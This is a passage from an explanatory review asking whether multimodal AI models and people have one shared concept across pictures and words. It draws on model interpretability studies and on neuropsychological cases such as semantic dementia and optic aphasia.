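Other studies also find that the benefit depends on the conditions. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarises earlier controlled studies as showing that learning to interpret images helps drawing more reliably than the reverse. But *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that learning to draw improved visual understanding in a network that used all the same weights for both tasks. *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) found that the benefit depended on the order of training and on which tasks the researchers paired.

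Some models also start with two different representations of the same photo, one for answering questions and one for drawing. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in six models, using 2,084 pairs of images that differed in one small respect, such as an object or its position. After ordinary changes in the pixels were allowed for, the drawing side responded more strongly to the difference in all six models and for all four kinds of change. Giving the question-answering side access to this information raised its scores by more than ordinary training on the same data did, although the extra components may account for some of the gain. The drawing side had evidently kept details about a photo that the question-answering side wasn't using, but both sides could still lead to a common representation of "cat" later on.

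### Same design, different training

To separate the effects of design and training on the narrow gate, Serra and colleagues kept a model's design fixed and changed its training. They trained one of their mixed-token models further while preventing the text from attending to the marker. The model learned to pass information through the image positions instead, and afterwards did almost as well with the marker blocked as with it available. Further training without this restriction left the gate in place. This suggests that a model with this design can have a gate but doesn't need one.

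In a second example, changing the training data improved some results on the invented facts without a new model design. The researchers added text questions and answers about half of the invented things and tested the models on the other half. SenseNova-U1's accuracy on the shapes of invented badges rose from 20% to 68%, and to 84% when some of the training examples also combined a drawing, a description of it and an answer in one response. The shapes of the tested badges still appeared only in pictures, so the model had become better at using in text what it had learned by drawing. Accuracy on shirt numbers stayed at zero.

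Conversely, different designs can allow the same connection. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) presents a method that takes an internal state from a model as it processes text and uses the model's own image generator to turn that state into a picture. It works in models that process text and images with the same weights, such as Show-o2, and in models with separate blocks that exchange information, such as BAGEL. As with patching, this shows that the image generator can use a state that came from text, but not that it does so whenever the model generates an image.

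A model's design therefore predicts where it could represent a photo and the word "cat" in the same way, and CLIP's design rules out a single state for all three tasks. The design predicts little else. Results differed greatly within a single design depending on what the encoder learned from, whether the model had to generate images, and whether its training connected one task to another. None of these studies trained all four designs on the same data and then tested them for a shared concept, so nobody can yet quantify how much each factor matters.

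## Do people have one concept of cat?

People seem to use the same concept when they see a cat, hear one purr or read about one, which inspired the idea that a model might have one concept of cat too. Researchers often compare models to people. Wu and colleagues named their semantic hub after a theory of the brain, and Goh and colleagues compared neurons in CLIP to human brain cells.

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots et al., 2024) compared ten models with existing brain scans of 16 people, who had thought about the meanings of 180 words while seeing each word in sentences or next to pictures. It tested whether concepts with similar representations in a model also produced similar brain activity. Vision-language models generally matched the brain better than language-only models did, even when the words came in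 sentences without pictures. But this measure, like nearest-neighbour overlap, compares only which concepts are similar to each other, so a good match doesn't show that either the model or people have a single state for a cat photo and the word "cat". If people don't have one, there is little reason to require it of a model.

### A hub and its spokes

The hub-and-spoke theory holds that people's knowledge of cats is partly shared and partly separate. Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues review the evidence for it in *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (2017), though they are not neutral, since they helped develop the theory. The spokes are brain regions that each handle one kind of information, such as how a cat looks, how it sounds or what people say about it. The hub connects the spokes and lies in the anterior temporal lobes, at the front of the brain region behind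 each temple. It encodes which things are similar in kind, across all the senses.

Lambon Ralph and colleagues give two reasons why concepts would be hard to learn if the spokes connected directly to one another, without a hub. First, people come across the relevant information at different times and through different senses, so they may hear a purr one day and read about whiskers a year later. Second, no single sense is enough to show which things belong together. A hairless cat looks unlike a Persian, and the word "cat" sounds more like "cap" than like "lion". Computer models with a common layer between the senses can learn such groupings, which would be hard for a system that only links one sense to another.

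Researchers can test the theory in healthy people by briefly disrupting a brain region with magnetic pulses, much like temporarily cutting a unit in the toy networks. Pulses to the anterior temporal lobe slowed people's responses to all kinds of things. Pulses to a region that encodes how to handle objects made people worse with man-made objects in particular. So both the hub and the spokes seem to contribute to what people know.

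### Losing the cat in words and in drawings

The main evidence for the hub comes from semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the anterior temporal lobes and, with them, people's knowledge of what things are. Patients can still speak fluently and grammatically, but may answer "How's your comprehension?" with "What's comprehension?" They lose knowledge of animals, objects and abstract ideas, though not simple knowledge of numbers, and do badly whether tested with words, pictures or sounds.

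Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, asked 19 patients to draw animals from their spoken names, the reverse of the usual picture-naming test. One patient at first drew a cat sitting in a typical pose. A year later, the patient's cat no longer had a curved spine and had a human smile. After two years, it stood on four straight legs, had no upright ears, and looked much like the patient's drawing of a horse. Another patient drew a duck with four legs.

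Picture naming declines similarly. Over a year and a half, a patient in an earlier study called a picture of an elephant "elephant", then "horse" twice, and finally "animal". In both drawing and naming, patients lose knowledge of a thing's distinctive features before knowledge of the features it shares with similar things. As with a model's unusual mistakes, these errors are more informative than a low score, because separate stores of knowledge for drawing and naming would have to decay in the same way to produce them.

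The naming and drawing examples come from different people, so they don't show that one person loses the same animals in both tasks. Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2000), in *Non-verbal semantic impairment in semantic dementia*, tested ten patients with words, pictures and sounds, and found that individual patients tended to fail on the same items in all three. But how familiar the items were also affected the scores, and two separate stores of knowledge that both lost unfamiliar things first would produce some of the same consistency, as in the example of the 100 animals.

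The patients did better with pictures than with names, whereas most of the vision-language models in the tests of factual knowledge did better with names. Bozeat and colleagues explain the patients' advantage without a separate store for pictures. A thing's appearance gives some clue to what it is, since an animal with legs probably walks, but the sound of its name gives almost none. A patient with a damaged store can therefore still get something right from a picture when the word no longer helps. So in people too, a gap between pictures and words is compatible with shared knowledge.

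Semantic dementia resembles the effect of cutting the only hidden unit in toy network A. But the disease affects a large area, so it could destroy both visual and verbal knowledge of cats even if they were held in separate, neighbouring parts of that area. Brain scans give some support to a common region, because the underside and outer side of the anterior temporal lobe respond to words, pictures and sounds.

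*Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* describes two alternatives to the view that the brain needs a hub. In one, concepts arise from the combined activity of regions for perception, action and language. In the other, language provides the structure that lets people generalise from one concept to another. Lambon Ralph and colleagues object that a fully distributed system would make it hard to explain why damage centred on one region affects nearly every kind of knowledge.

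### When only the sight of a thing fails

People with optic aphasia have trouble naming things they see, but can name the same things by touch or from a definition. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* (Veronelli, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2024) describes AA, an 81-year-old woman who developed the condition after a stroke.

| What AA had to do | Correct |
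|---|---|
| Name objects by sight | 12 of 25 |
| Name the same objects by touch | 22 of 25 |
| Name things from their definitions | 36 of 38 |
| Sort pictures into categories | 32 of 32 |
| Mime the use of an object she saw | 7 of 15 |
| Mime the use of an object she heard named | 15 of 15 |

In many of her mistakes, AA repeated an earlier answer. After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she called a pair of tweezers a pencil sharpener, and an old telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past". Veronelli and colleagues point out that "of the past" suggests she had grasped something about the token, even though she couldn't name it.

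Some researchers have explained optic aphasia by proposing two stores of knowledge, one visual and one verbal, with a broken connection between them. On this view, AA has visual knowledge of tweezers, which lets her sort them correctly, but she can't use it to retrieve the verbal knowledge she needs to name them. People would then have two concepts of tweezers and two of cats, with each pair normally working together so well that it seems like one concept.

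Hillis and Caramazza (1995), in *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual and Semantic Processing*, tested this explanation on DHY, another patient with optic aphasia. DHY did well on the usual tasks that don't require naming, which others had taken as evidence of an intact visual store. But DHY did far worse when the researchers changed the tasks to require more detailed knowledge. Someone can separate pictures of animals from pictures of tools without knowing exactly which animals they show. Hillis and Caramazza conclude that there is a single store and that DHY could reach only part of it from sight.

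AA's perfect score for sorting pictures may also reflect an easy test. She scored below the normal range when choosing which of two pictures went best with a third, but this may be partly because she couldn't see the right half of her visual field. On one version of the test, 25 of her 35 errors came from choosing the picture on the left. Her trouble miming how objects are used is harder to reconcile with intact visual knowledge. A problem with movement alone can't explain it, because she could mime every use when she heard the object's name.

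Mozer, Sitton and Farah (1997), in *A Superadditive-Impairment Theory of Optic Aphasia*, use a computer model to show how partial damage to two pathways could produce a problem that looks specific to naming things by sight. One pathway leads from sight to meaning, and the other from meaning to names. If each passes on 70% of its signal and a correct response needs at least 60% of the original, a task that uses only one pathway would still succeed. Naming a seen object uses both, so only 49% of the signal would get through and the response would fail.

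| Task | Damaged pathways it uses | Signal left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mime the use of a seen object | Sight to meaning | 70% | Correct |
| Name a thing from a spoken clue | Meaning to names | 70% | Correct |
| Name a seen object | Both | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Wrong |

All three tasks use the same store of meanings, but only naming by sight fails. AA doesn't fit this simple version because she also had trouble miming what she saw. However, heavier damage to the pathway from sight to meaning would impair miming as well.

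Naming may also fail first because it is the harder task. McGuire and Plaut (1997), in *Systematicity and Specialization in Semantics*, trained a network to convert several kinds of input into several kinds of output through shared internal representations. Things that look alike often have similar uses but rarely have similar names, so a small error in processing what is seen can leave a gesture showing the object's use nearly right and the name completely wrong. After damage, the network reproduced the main features of optic aphasia, even though no part of it was reserved for pictures or words.

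### Two patients with opposite problems

Neuropsychologists often look for a double dissociation, in which one patient or group fails at task X but not Y, and another fails at Y but not X. This is stronger evidence than a single patient who fails only at X, because X might just be harder. *Why Are the Right and Left Hemisphere Conceptual Representations Different?* lists an example from Whitehouse, who tested people's memory for words and pictures. Damage to the left side of the brain selectively affected memory for words, while damage to the right mainly affected memory for pictures.

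A double dissociation shows that the two tasks depend on something different, but not where the difference lies. If one copy of toy network A loses the connection from the photo to its hidden unit, it fails on the photo but still answers questions about the word. If another copy loses the connection from the word instead, it fails on the word but still recognises the photo. The two copies show a perfect double dissociation even though each has only one state for cat, because they differ in the connections leading to that state.

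A patient's trouble with one category of things can also mislead, because it doesn't prove that the brain stores that category separately. Hart and Gordon, in *Neural subsystems for object knowledge*, describe K.R., who couldn't name animals from pictures or sounds but named other things easily. They argue that K.R.'s full pattern of problems reveals a division between visual and verbal knowledge. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a network whose knowledge was divided into what things look like and what they are for, with no division between living and non-living things. Damage to the visual part still affected mainly living things, because knowledge of them depends more on their looks.

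Damage to the same store can produce different patterns of loss. People who have had the brain infection herpes simplex encephalitis often know less about animals than about man-made objects. This pattern is very rare in semantic dementia, although the damaged areas overlap heavily. Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe how a computer model with a hub can reproduce both patterns. Gradual damage to the hub affected all categories. Sudden damage followed by retraining left the model worse at animals than at man-made objects, because animals resemble one another more and are therefore harder to relearn. If a researcher removed part of a vision-language model and then trained it further, a loss limited to cats would likewise be weak evidence of a separate store for cats.

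Clues can help to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that a patient can't retrieve. Lambon Ralph and colleagues compare semantic dementia with semantic aphasia, in which patients have trouble controlling what they retrieve. Patients with either condition will probably fail to name a tiger when shown one. Those with semantic aphasia often succeed when given the first sound, "t", which shows that they still had the knowledge. Those with semantic dementia still fail. If the clue is "l" instead, patients with semantic aphasia often answer "lion".

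### Pictures and words in the healthy brain

Researchers using electrodes in people's brains have found neurons, often called concept cells, that respond to a particular object whatever its size or the angle of view. At the extreme, a single neuron might represent one person, or one's own cat. Anand and colleagues describe this idea as controversial and contrast it with recordings from monkeys, in which neurons responded to different, overlapping aspects of an object. The patients' drawings seem to fit the monkey recordings better, since cats lost their ears and posture bit by bit instead of vanishing all at once. But the drawings are indirect evidence, and Anand and colleagues say that connecting them with cells would require recordings from neurons. Even a neuron that responds to a cat from every angle would count as a shared concept in the sense used here only if it also responded to words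 for cats.

Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) compared pictures and words more directly in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space of perceived similarities*. They asked 63 people to arrange 100 photos on a screen so that similar ones were close together. In another session, at least a week apart, the same people arranged captions of those photos. Averaged over everyone, the two arrangements had a correlation of 0.781. The match also appeared in the first session, when each person had worked with only the photos or only the captions, so memory of the other set can't explain it. Between individuals the correlation was only 0.161, so most of the agreement emerged after averaging, and the average may not describe any one person's concept.

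The researchers then used the arrangements to predict brain activity in eight other people who had viewed the photos. The photo and caption arrangements predicted it about equally well, with peak correlations of 0.363 and 0.353, and in much the same visual regions. Simkova and colleagues warn against concluding that the brain has a code independent of both pictures and words, because the similarities closely resembled how the visual system encodes what people see.

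As with models, matching arrangements don't establish a common state. Tests of transfer come closer to doing so. Simkova and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nikolaus and colleagues in which models fitted to brain activity during viewing also predicted activity during language comprehension, and vice versa. This is like training a probe on photos and testing it on text. The result rules out completely different patterns of brain activity for viewing and language comprehension. But people who read about a cat may also picture one, so the activity could match because the word led to a visual image, not because seeing and reading both lead to a separate, common concept.

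Later versions of the hub-and-spoke theory allow for something between a single store and several. *Graded modality-specific specialisation in semantics* (Plaut, 2002) presents a network of this kind. As Lambon Ralph and colleagues explain, its connections are stronger over short distances. Units in the middle of its hub contribute equally to every task, while those near the visual input contribute more to tasks such as naming pictures. Scans of the anterior temporal lobe show a similar gradient. One region responds to all kinds of input, areas nearer the middle of the brain respond more to pictures, and areas higher up respond more to speech. There is no sharp border between a visual concept of cat and a verbal one.

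### What would make it one concept?

Even a complete map of the brain wouldn't settle how much two uses must share to count as uses of one concept. Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe two long-standing positions in philosophy and cognitive science. One is that a concept consists of what a person has gathered from language and experience, such as the look of a cat, its purr and the things people say about it. The other is that such features aren't enough, and that thinking also requires a symbol that doesn't depend on any particular experience and that the mind can manipulate. Lambon Ralph and colleagues object that the symbolic view doesn't explain where the symbol comes from or how it becomes connected to the features.

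The two positions give different ways to count concepts. If a concept is a collection of knowledge, a person's concept of cat has many parts, and some can be available from sight but not from speech. If a concept is a symbol, having one symbol for cat could be enough for a person to have a single concept, even if the knowledge attached to it is scattered.

The symbolic view also suggests testing whether people can freely combine what they learn from different sources. Someone who hears that the neighbours' cat is diabetic, and later sees that cat eating a cake, can work out that it may be in danger. They are combining a fact from speech with one from sight, which works only if both are about the same animal. Idefics2 did something similar when it followed an instruction learned from text to name the young of animals in photos. It mostly managed this only when researchers put the instruction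 in the right place. People can have such limits too. AA could connect an object's name with knowledge of how to use it, but often couldn't make that connection when shown the object.

AA could use some of her knowledge of the objects from every route and some only from certain routes, so these findings don't show that she had no concept of them or that she had exactly two. The same applies to the patients with semantic dementia, who lose a concept gradually. Anand and colleagues found that an animal's size is among the facts that last longest, so a patient may still draw the horse larger than the cat even after they have started leaving the ears off both.

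Whether people have a single concept of cat may have no yes-or-no answer, and it would be unreasonable to insist on one for a model. It is more useful to ask which knowledge about cats is shared between which tasks. One could gradually weaken a model's representation of cats and record when each detail disappears from its captions and from its answers to typed questions. If details about ears disappeared before details about size in both, the two tasks would probably depend on the same knowledge of ears and size. If ears disappeared from the captions but not from the typed answers, then at least the knowledge of ears would be stored separately for the two tasks or reached by a separate route.
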